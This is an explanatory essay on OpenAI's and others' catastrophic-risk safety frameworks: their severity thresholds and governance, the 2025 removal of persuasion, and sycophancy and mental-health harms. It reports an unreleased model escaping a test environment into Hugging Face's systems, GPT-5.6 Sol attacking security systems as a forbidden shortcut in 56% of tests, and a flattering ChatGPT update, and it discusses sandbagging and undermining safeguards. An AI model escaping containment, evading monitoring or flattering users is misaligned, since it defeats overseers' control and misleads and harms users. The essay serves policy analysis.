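# Harms that catastrophic-risk frameworks leave out, and what AI companies' safety staff can do about them

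## What do safety frameworks cover, and what else do safety teams do?

A safety framework is a published policy that commits an AI company to testing its models for a few catastrophic dangers, and to putting safeguards in place before it releases or further develops a model that poses them. OpenAI first published one in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also have frameworks. The dangers in OpenAI's include a model helping someone create a biological weapon, assisting hackers, or improving itself and escaping human control (Fortune, 2025).

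Many of the harms that have drawn public attention since 2025 fall outside catastrophic-risk frameworks. An update made ChatGPT flatter its users. People in distress confided in companion chatbots, which serve as a friend or partner. Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler. Whether these cases show that narrow frameworks left safety staff powerless depends on what the frameworks require of companies and what else those companies do about safety.

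### From threat model to release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, is a good example because it spells out each step. The process starts with a threat model, which describes how something a model can do could lead to severe harm. The policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A danger becomes a "tracked category", which OpenAI tests for at every covered release, if it meets five criteria. It must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. An everyday harm that builds up slowly across many users, and that a company could still put right, fails this last criterion however large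 the total.

Three categories met the criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research, including work on the system itself). OpenAI named five more "research categories", which it promised to study but does not yet track:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
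- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

Persuasion, a category in the earlier version, dropped out.

Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. In biology, for instance, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

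OpenAI runs automated capability tests on every covered model and sometimes adds slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, and gives it the best available tools, to learn how much a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff record the findings in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which matches each way the harm could happen to a specific protection and gives evidence that the protection works. This report must cover harm caused by a malicious user and harm caused by a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions).

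OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release to the public, AI agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, and major changes in how it offers an existing model. It covers a smaller update only if the model's capabilities have risen unexpectedly and significantly, so an update that changes only a chatbot's manner would ordinarily need no new tests.

OpenAI first used the top threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it was pausing internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. Three weeks later, it had firmer evidence of that capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which experts directed the model at a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws and combined them into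 working attacks. By then, the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On one set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the model on 3 September.

So a finding in a tracked category can slow a launch, though the framework was not the only reason for the slowdown here. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI also did not follow the framework exactly. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development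 until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, but OpenAI stopped only some work and continued smaller training runs under tighter controls.

The July breach also exposed a weakness in any policy that ties safeguards to estimated capability. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so its monitoring was not running on that model, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has since promised to revise the framework.

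### The Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the process. It approves the threat models, decides whether the framework covers a release when that is unclear, and reads both reports. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on launches, but "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision under rules in an appendix to the company's framework. Leadership may reject the group's advice and accept whatever risk remains. It can also act without the group's participation, and the appendix specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The board of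 directors oversees Leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse them.

The rule that a dangerous model must wait for safeguards can therefore block a launch on paper, but the chief executive applies it, with the board in reserve. The advisory group is guaranteed only a hearing. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee with an ordinary objection can count on much less. The framework also lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of the policy or about how OpenAI carries it out. Because these concerns must be about the framework, someone worried about a harm that OpenAI does not track will usually need another route.

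### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy regulators. It serves as the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, and as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

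The two only partly overlap. The regulatory document has four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also sets a lower threshold for severity. In this document too, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

The short passage on OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan is more relevant to harms outside the catastrophic categories. OpenAI says the plan covers more than the incidents it must report by law. An employee's warning, a user's complaint or a call from a journalist can each trigger an assessment, and response teams then investigate and contain the problem. Staff can use the plan to raise harms outside those categories, though mainly once there is an incident to report.

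### Safety work outside the frameworks

OpenAI says in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework that its wider "safety stack" deals with many harms below the framework's threshold. That stack includes several kinds of work, which differ in how much influence they have over a launch.

Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a product, and investigators look for people who break them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two examples, restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying and disrupting covert influence operations. Investigators can close accounts, but they work on products already in use, so they rarely have a chance to stop a release. They are also better placed to catch users who abuse a model than to notice when a model treats ordinary users badly.

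Written rules for model behaviour apply earlier, during training. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow rules it calls the Model Spec. Such rules can cover flattery or romantic role-play as easily as weapons, which makes them the broadest of these channels. Staff can appeal to them as a standard, but they stop a launch only if someone tests the model against them and a person with authority treats failure as a reason to wait.

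Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, supplies this kind of evidence. If a fault falls in a tracked category, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group. The framework designates no recipient for other findings, such as evidence that a chatbot encourages a user's delusions.

Child safety is a separate area of work for safety staff and increasingly has its own laws. OpenAI's June policy agenda (2026) put youth safety under a separate heading from the safety of frontier models. In October, the company published a community safety report with new protections for teenagers, which its *Safety* news page lists. A legal duty can in principle delay a product's release as firmly as any framework. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), in the summary that accompanied Astra's release, reports that the model applied age-appropriate limits more consistently than its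 predecessor but mentions no standard that it had to meet before release.

The remaining process is product review, in which a company tests a new version and decides whether to release it. The people in charge can hold a version back for any reason, but until at least the spring of 2025, OpenAI had no rule that bad behaviour counted as one. After an update that April made its model flatter users, OpenAI admitted that its testing of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its testing for tracked risks (quoted by Constellation Research). It also promised that problems with personality or behaviour would block a launch (reproduced in Willison 2025).

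OpenAI has since required Astra to pass what it calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before employees could use the model in their work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a fuller system in November 2026. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The tests the news report describes for the first step look for models that bypass security restrictions or misbehave in coding work. These problems are very different from flattery and emotional dependence, but the tests show that a company can make a model's behaviour, as well as its skill, a condition of wider use.

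### Capability and propensity

The distinction between what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do without being asked (its propensities) matters throughout this subject.

The Astra tests illustrate both. To measure capability, OpenAI ran ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. To measure propensity, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, which was to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of these tests, which OpenAI ran without the usual safeguards. Astra never did, despite being the more capable model, so a model's capability is not a good guide to its propensity, or the reverse.

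OpenAI defines its tracked categories by capability alone. It deliberately removes the model's tendency to refuse by testing a version that hardly refuses anything, which is sensible if the worry is a terrorist who will work hard to get round refusals. OpenAI considers propensity mainly after a model has crossed a threshold, when the company must show that the model will not cause the harm by itself, and in two research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which it defines as "ability and propensity". Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their welfare, is a propensity. Any fluent chatbot can flatter, so a test of the most a model can do would not show whether it is sycophantic.

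### Scope, ownership and mandate

People who say that frameworks are too narrow may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Anyone can check whether a harm lies outside a company's framework by reading the published text. For most of the cases since 2025, it is fairly easy to establish that it does.

Leaving a harm out of a safety framework doesn't mean that no other process in the company has power over it. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it assigned the problem in the same document to the Model Spec, its usage policies and its misuse investigators. It is harder to establish whether any of these three could have stopped a launch, because that takes evidence about who raised the problem in particular decisions, who heard it, and who was able to say no.

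The claim about mandate is that staff, money and authority have moved toward the tracked risks and away from the rest. OpenAI explains its high bar by saying that the most severe risks should receive attention in proportion to their magnitude. Because attention is limited, this gives some reason to suspect such a shift, but it does not show that one happened. A company could keep a narrow framework and double its child-safety staff in the same year. Establishing the claim would require comparing teams, budgets and decision-making power before and after the framework took its present form.

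## How severe must a harm be before a framework counts it?

Companies and legislators measure severity in deaths, injuries and money, but their thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, California and New York start at 51, and the European Union gives no figure. For harms that reach chatbot users one at a time, the threshold matters less than whether a definition adds separate injuries together. Some definitions count only a single large event, so they exclude these harms no matter how many people are injured.

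### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI uses two thresholds. The Preparedness Framework sets the bar at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the Frontier Governance Framework sets it at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's bar is at least 40 times higher in lives and 200 times higher in money. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, and explains that the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own evolving practice and can go beyond what the law requires.

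The lower figures closely follow California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, gives the full definition of a "catastrophic risk". The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

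- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

OpenAI's summary mentions only deaths, while California also counts serious injuries. This probably makes little difference, because OpenAI offers its figures as examples and says its "systemic risks" include everything California calls catastrophic.

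New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. It adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage, so a scandal that cut a company's market value by billions of dollars would not qualify. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

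Both states had considered a higher casualty threshold. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. New York's original bill required 100 or more, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Legislators in both states halved that number but kept the $1 billion threshold.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, defines "systemic risk" without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can use voluntarily to meet their duties under the Act for general-purpose AI, adopts this definition. Under the code, such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

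Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published frameworks by late 2025, all of which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). When Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new version of its framework that September, it described the severity of one newly added danger in words, as expected harm "at severe scale". Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's was at version 2.2 in May 2025, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

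California requires every large developer to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk as the state defines it, whatever wording the company prefers. A developer is large if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

| Document | Deaths or injuries | Money | Single incident? | Other conditions |
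|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified | Four further criteria for a tracked category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes | Figures are examples of a wider definition |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | One of three listed behaviours |
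| New York, RAISE Act (in force from 2027) | Same as California | Same, but lost share value does not count | Yes | Same three behaviours |
| EU code of practice (2025) | No figure | No figure | No | Specific to the most advanced capabilities; significant effect on the EU market; can spread at scale |
| Google DeepMind, announcement (2025) | "Severe scale" | No figure | Not specified | Wording for one category |

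### What the figures decide

OpenAI uses its severity threshold to help choose which dangers to track. After that, it relies on tests of what a new model can do, rather than estimating how many people the model could kill and comparing that number with the threshold.

In OpenAI's two frameworks, the severity figure is only loosely connected to the tests. The Frontier Governance Framework, the regulatory document, sorts models into tiers of risk. For biology and cyber offence, it describes Tiers 2 and 3 in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for its High and Critical thresholds. Its severity figure is at least 40 times lower, yet a model needs about the same level of skill to move up a tier as to cross the matching threshold.

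California's law has a lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework, but its list of behaviours excludes most of the smaller harms this could in principle add. A chatbot that flatters its users or reinforces a delusion is not helping to build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading anyone's control. The crimes on the list are murder, assault, extortion and theft, which do not include encouraging a suicide. These harms would still fall outside the definition if California cut its figure from 50 people to five.

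From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the state has not scheduled any review of the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York left more room for change, because the office that will enforce the RAISE Act must publish annual reports from January 2028, including any amendments it recommends to the law.

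### One incident or many small harms

Suppose a product gravely injures a fraction r of its N users, one at a time. The total number of injuries is N × r. If the product becomes popular enough, a rule that adds up injuries will count this as a catastrophe, but a rule that applies to each incident separately never will, because each incident involves one person. An explosion that seriously injures 60 people exceeds California's figure, while a fault that injures 6,000 people in 6,000 separate conversations does not.

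A lawyer might reply that the incident is the faulty update, which the company sent to everyone on the same day. This argument has some basis, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" but not an "incident". But the lawyer would still have to show that the model did one of the three listed things.

California has good reason to require that the harm come from a single incident. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If California added up injuries across all of them, just over one serious injury per 16 million users would be enough to pass 50. Almost any product used by a tenth of humanity would then count as catastrophic, so the definition would mainly pick out popular products.

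It is also easier to establish what caused a harm when it comes from one event. After a cyberattack on a hospital, investigators can trace a single chain of events. When the harm is spread across thousands of private conversations, they would have to find out what else was happening in each person's life, and some of these people would have come to harm anyway.

These objections apply to a crude total, but harms can be added up in other ways. A regulator could set a rate, such as serious injuries per million users, and compare it with the rate among similar people who do not use the product. Neither state has done this. Under the single-incident rule, a harm spread across many users stays outside the definition even when its total is very large and its cause is well established.

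OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify whether the victims must be harmed in the same incident, so on the wording alone, separate injuries could be added up.

### A worked example

OpenAI has published figures that can be used to test this. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, around 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that with some 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once.

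The estimates are rough, partly because the conversations are so rare that even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of these conversations. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people, which is most of the estimated 560,000. OpenAI does not give its actual error rate, and it expects the estimates to change as its methods improve.

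Now suppose that ChatGPT gravely injured 1% of those 560,000 people:

560,000 × 0.01 = 5,600

The 1% figure is invented. Nobody knows the true share, and it could be far below 1%, because signs of illness don't establish that a chatbot injured anyone. People had psychotic episodes long before chatbots existed, and someone who is already ill may well talk to ChatGPT about it.

On this assumption, 5,600 people would count as "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework. Under California's rule, the same injuries would be 5,600 incidents with one victim each, far below the threshold of 50.

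If the chatbot gravely injured only 0.1% of the group, the total would be 560, which is below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. At 0.01%, the total would be 56, which would still exceed California's threshold if the state added injuries together.

A rule that added up injuries would also have to specify a period, unlike a rule about single incidents. OpenAI's estimate covers one week. Over a year, the number of people who show such signs could be much higher if they are mostly different people each week, or only slightly higher if they are mostly the same people.

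### The five criteria

OpenAI based its five criteria for a tracked category partly on Meta's framework. The invented case fits some of these criteria well and others poorly.

For a harm to count as **plausible**, OpenAI has to be able to identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible. For example, a frightened user comes to believe that aircraft are targeting him, the chatbot agrees with him over hundreds of messages, and he stops listening to anyone who could help. OpenAI takes this possibility seriously enough to train its models not to affirm such beliefs. Studies of how chatbots affect their users would be needed to show how often this pathway ends in injury, but the criterion requires only that the pathway be believable, so the case probably meets it.

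A harm is **measurable** if OpenAI can build or adopt "capability evaluations" that closely track the potential for it. One of OpenAI's existing tests consists of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The version of GPT-5 released in October 2025 behaved as intended 92% of the time on this test, compared with 27% for the previous version. However, this test measures propensity, not capability. The earlier version was presumably just as able to give a good answer, and the update changed what it tended to say. Read literally, the criterion therefore excludes the tests that would be most useful here.

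It is also unclear how closely these tests track harm. In the test, the share of bad answers fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, but OpenAI estimated a drop of only 65% in real conversations. The clinicians who graded answers in this and related areas agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the scores do not measure how often the models give bad answers in ordinary use. Even if they did, they would not measure how many bad answers lead to an injury. The case fails under the wording as written and is doubtful even under a more generous reading.

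With 5,600 grave injuries, the case counts as **severe** if OpenAI adds separate injuries together and accepts that a psychiatric injury can be grave. Its definition leaves both points open. The chatbot would have to gravely injure about 0.36% of the 560,000 people to reach 2,000.

Under the **net new** criterion, the case can reasonably be considered new in scale and cost, but only for injuries that would not have happened otherwise. In 2021, people could already find others online who would encourage a delusion, and many would have become ill without any encouragement. But nobody could give hundreds of millions of people a fluent companion that was available all night and cost almost nothing to run. The criterion also refers to a "threat actor", which fits badly because the case involves a company and its product, with no attacker.

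**Instantaneous or irremediable.** Whether the harm is immediate or beyond remedy depends on what counts as the outcome. If each death is an outcome, the case meets the criterion, because a suicide is immediate and irreversible. If the outcome is the total of 5,600 injuries, the case does not meet it, because the harm builds up over time and the company can reduce it by changing the model, as OpenAI did in October 2025. The second reading fits the text better, because the criterion is about harms on the scale of thousands. But changing the model only protects future users and does not help those already hurt.

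So the main obstacles are the criteria on measurement and timing, which don't depend on the number of victims. If OpenAI lowered its threshold from thousands of people to 50 and changed nothing else, the case would still fail those two criteria.

OpenAI can make a danger a research category if the danger could cause or contribute to severe harm but does not meet all five criteria. It then commits to working out how the harm might happen, improving ways to measure it, and publishing summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group, which advises on launches, receives the results of periodic reviews and considers whether to change the framework. If OpenAI treated users' distress in this way, the group would regularly see evidence about it, though a bad result would not by itself hold up a release.

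### The case for a high bar

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the gravest risks receive attention in proportion to their magnitude. This reason is strongest for harms that would be disastrous before anyone could learn from them. OpenAI notes that experience with earlier releases provides important information about existing risks, but that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. If a model could help terrorists make a pathogen, for example, the company would need to prevent this before release, because fixing the model after an attack would be too late. Problems with a chatbot's manner can more feasibly be corrected after release, although the company would then be learning from harm to its users.

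If a framework tracked every harm a chatbot can cause, staff would have to prepare threat models, tests and reports for each one, and might do so less carefully for biological weapons.

The argument about proportion is weaker than it looks, however, because expected harm depends on a disaster's probability as well as its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A harm that was certain to kill 1,000 users one by one would have the same expected toll, yet it would fall short of OpenAI's bar. Societies recover less easily from a million deaths at once, which is a reason to give the disaster priority, but it does not show that the smaller, certain harm should have no binding test before release.

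OpenAI's answer is that its other safety work deals with many harms below the Preparedness Framework's severity threshold. For example, more than 170 clinicians helped with its mental health update, in which OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. This commits OpenAI to measuring something the framework leaves out. But OpenAI did not announce a score that a model must reach, so we can't easily tell whether a poor result would delay a launch.

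### A threshold without a number

The EU code comes closest to covering the worked example. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, the same four that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories are also expected to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. Public mental health is one of the examples that the European Commission tells them to consider.

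The code also treats scale differently. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the number of people who use a model as a possible source of risk, along with the model's propensities, such as a tendency to manipulate or deceive. A harm is more likely to count as systemic if it is fast or hard to reverse, but it needn't be either. Thousands of separate injuries that built up slowly could therefore qualify, even though they would fail California's single-incident rule and probably OpenAI's fifth criterion. The code also has a separate duty to report incidents, which covers serious harm to one person's mental health.

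The difficulty is that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission to enforce this requirement strictly. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they asked it to make clear that the obligations apply only to such risks.

Harm to distressed users may not meet that condition, because older and weaker chatbots can also reinforce delusions, and may be worse. OpenAI reported that clinicians who compared answers to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. A company could cite results like these to argue that the danger comes from how a model behaves and how many people use it, and is not specific to advanced capabilities. It could then consider public mental health,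 as the code asks, and still conclude that the risk is not systemic.

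## Why was persuasion taken out, and what happened when law put manipulation back?

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, after deciding that it did not fit its new criteria. In May 2026, a closely related danger, harmful manipulation, appeared in a second framework that OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators. But OpenAI has set no graded levels for manipulation and prefers to look for it after release. Both categories mainly cover people who use a model to influence others, so neither fits the case of a user who grows dependent on a chatbot.

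### The 2023 scale

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI chose these four categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably foresee. Persuasion covered the risk that a model's writing or conversation would change people's beliefs or lead them to act on new ones. The category also included tests for deception and for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away secrets or access.

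OpenAI graded models by comparing them with human persuaders. People usually need a lot of time and skill to produce very persuasive content, such as a polished podcast or a one-to-one conversation with a voter, but a model can produce any amount of content at its own level of persuasiveness for almost no cost. OpenAI therefore asked which kinds of human persuasion a model would make cheap.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI expected to follow |
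|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Little change, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing or talk, such as an op-ed from a reputable outlet | Significant help for scams, biased journalism and efforts to get out the vote |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

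OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. If a model still scored High in any category with its safeguards in place, OpenAI could not release it. If it still scored Critical, OpenAI could not develop it further. On paper, a High score for persuasion could stop a release just as a High score for biological weapons could.

The upper levels were easier to describe than to measure. Researchers can compare a model with a newspaper columnist by asking readers how strongly they hold a view before and after reading. Designing a test for influence over a whole country is much harder. OpenAI itself called its thresholds speculative.

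The scale would probably also have missed some of the harms that became public in 2025. It measured how well a model could persuade, which is a capability, whereas flattery is a propensity. A chatbot that agrees with whatever a user already believes may not be changing the user's mind. The Critical level came closest to covering these harms because it included persuading people to act against their own interests, but a model reached it only if it could persuade almost anyone to do so. A chatbot that persuaded only a small number of vulnerable users would have scored lower.

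### OpenAI's reasons for the removal

OpenAI explained the change in a short passage of the April 2025 version. It argued that persuasion did not qualify, because the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its own contribution, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

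Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before releasing them. It would instead address that risk through the Model Spec, usage policies and misuse investigators.

OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. It may have been severity, which OpenAI defines in terms of deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election might cause none of these, however much it mattered. But OpenAI had expected the most persuasive models to be weapons for controlling whole countries, and it is hard to see how that would not be severe. The exclusion makes more sense for the propaganda that models could produce in 2025 than for the highest level of risk on the old scale.

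The appeal to society also works better for some kinds of persuasion than for others. A record of where a video came from can help someone who would otherwise mistake a fake for real footage. Such a record does little for a person in a long conversation with ChatGPT, who already knows the words come from an AI.

OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear and radiological threats, so that the Safety Advisory Group would continue to see evidence about it. Only fragments of the old persuasion category survive in the research categories. OpenAI mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy, because it might help a model carry out a cyberattack, and deception under undermining safeguards, because a model might use it to escape oversight. Neither entry covers a model's influence on ordinary users.

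In the passage that put persuasion outside the framework, OpenAI promised to continue studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. It therefore recognised a connection between persuasion and users' emotional lives, but it did not commit there to acting on the research before a release. Its promise to publish capability results covers only the tracked categories.

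### Critics and supporters

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In the remarks that Goldman and Kahn quote, he was objecting that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, and not to the removal of persuasion. He was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

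Other critics did object to the removal of persuasion. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might give risks a lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing them.

The objection most relevant to the later chatbot cases came from Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, who argued that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to particular people, such as children or those who know little about AI. OpenAI defines severe harm by how many people are hurt, whereas Radsch was concerned with who is exposed. A model could have little effect on most adults and still be dangerous for a lonely teenager.

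Some people outside OpenAI found the removal reasonable. A safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously thought OpenAI could deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He pointed out that persuasion is hard to test for before release and is a vaguer category than cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Persuasion can also be useful. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

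The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly says that dropping persuasion "seems right" and that the new version has a more sensible structure. Its author was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but less worried about models' ability to change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

These are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI had a reliable test for persuasion. They are weaker reasons for dropping persuasion from the framework altogether, because OpenAI created its research categories partly for capabilities it cannot yet measure rigorously.

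The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more detailed case against the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He concludes by elimination that persuasion must have failed the fifth criterion, which covers only harms that are immediate or beyond remedy. He accepts that a company has a good reason to leave out a harm if people can deal with it after it starts, but he argues that persuasion can prevent the remedy. Once a model has convinced people of something, they may no longer want to stop it. A model at the old Critical level could even convince people that it was not Critical.

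This argument is strong for an extraordinarily persuasive model but weaker for ordinary propaganda, which journalists and opponents can answer. Mowshowitz agrees that other teams and society at large should handle the Medium risks. He mainly disagrees with OpenAI about when to start testing. The company could restore the category once models approached the dangerous levels, but without regular tests it might not notice that they had.

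The 2025 revision also removed a process that might have brought new harms into the framework. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks it had not yet identified, and to consider adding categories for them. Mowshowitz regretted the removal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed it, arguing that the idea had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it anyway. If that is right, the promise had done little for staff. OpenAI still reviews its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant.

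### Manipulation returns through European rules

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Its threshold is harm "at severe scale", which leaves more room for political and social harm than OpenAI's definition does, although Google DeepMind still has to decide what counts as severe.

European rules at first seemed likely to follow OpenAI. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with the latest draft of the EU's code of practice, which had changed testing for disinformation and threats to democracy from mandatory to voluntary. The final code was stricter and made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

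OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four categories. The manipulation category almost certainly comes from the EU, because swaying voters is not on California's list of catastrophic behaviours.

OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference, and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. The definition is wider than these examples and could arguably cover a chatbot designed to keep lonely users talking. But "strategic" suggests a deliberate plan, so the definition would be hard to apply to a chatbot that encourages dependence as an accidental result of its training.

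For the other three categories, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and describes three tiers of capability. But it is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess the risk of manipulation, and has set no tiers for it. OpenAI calls this approach "exploratory" because manipulation is such a new area of systemic risk.

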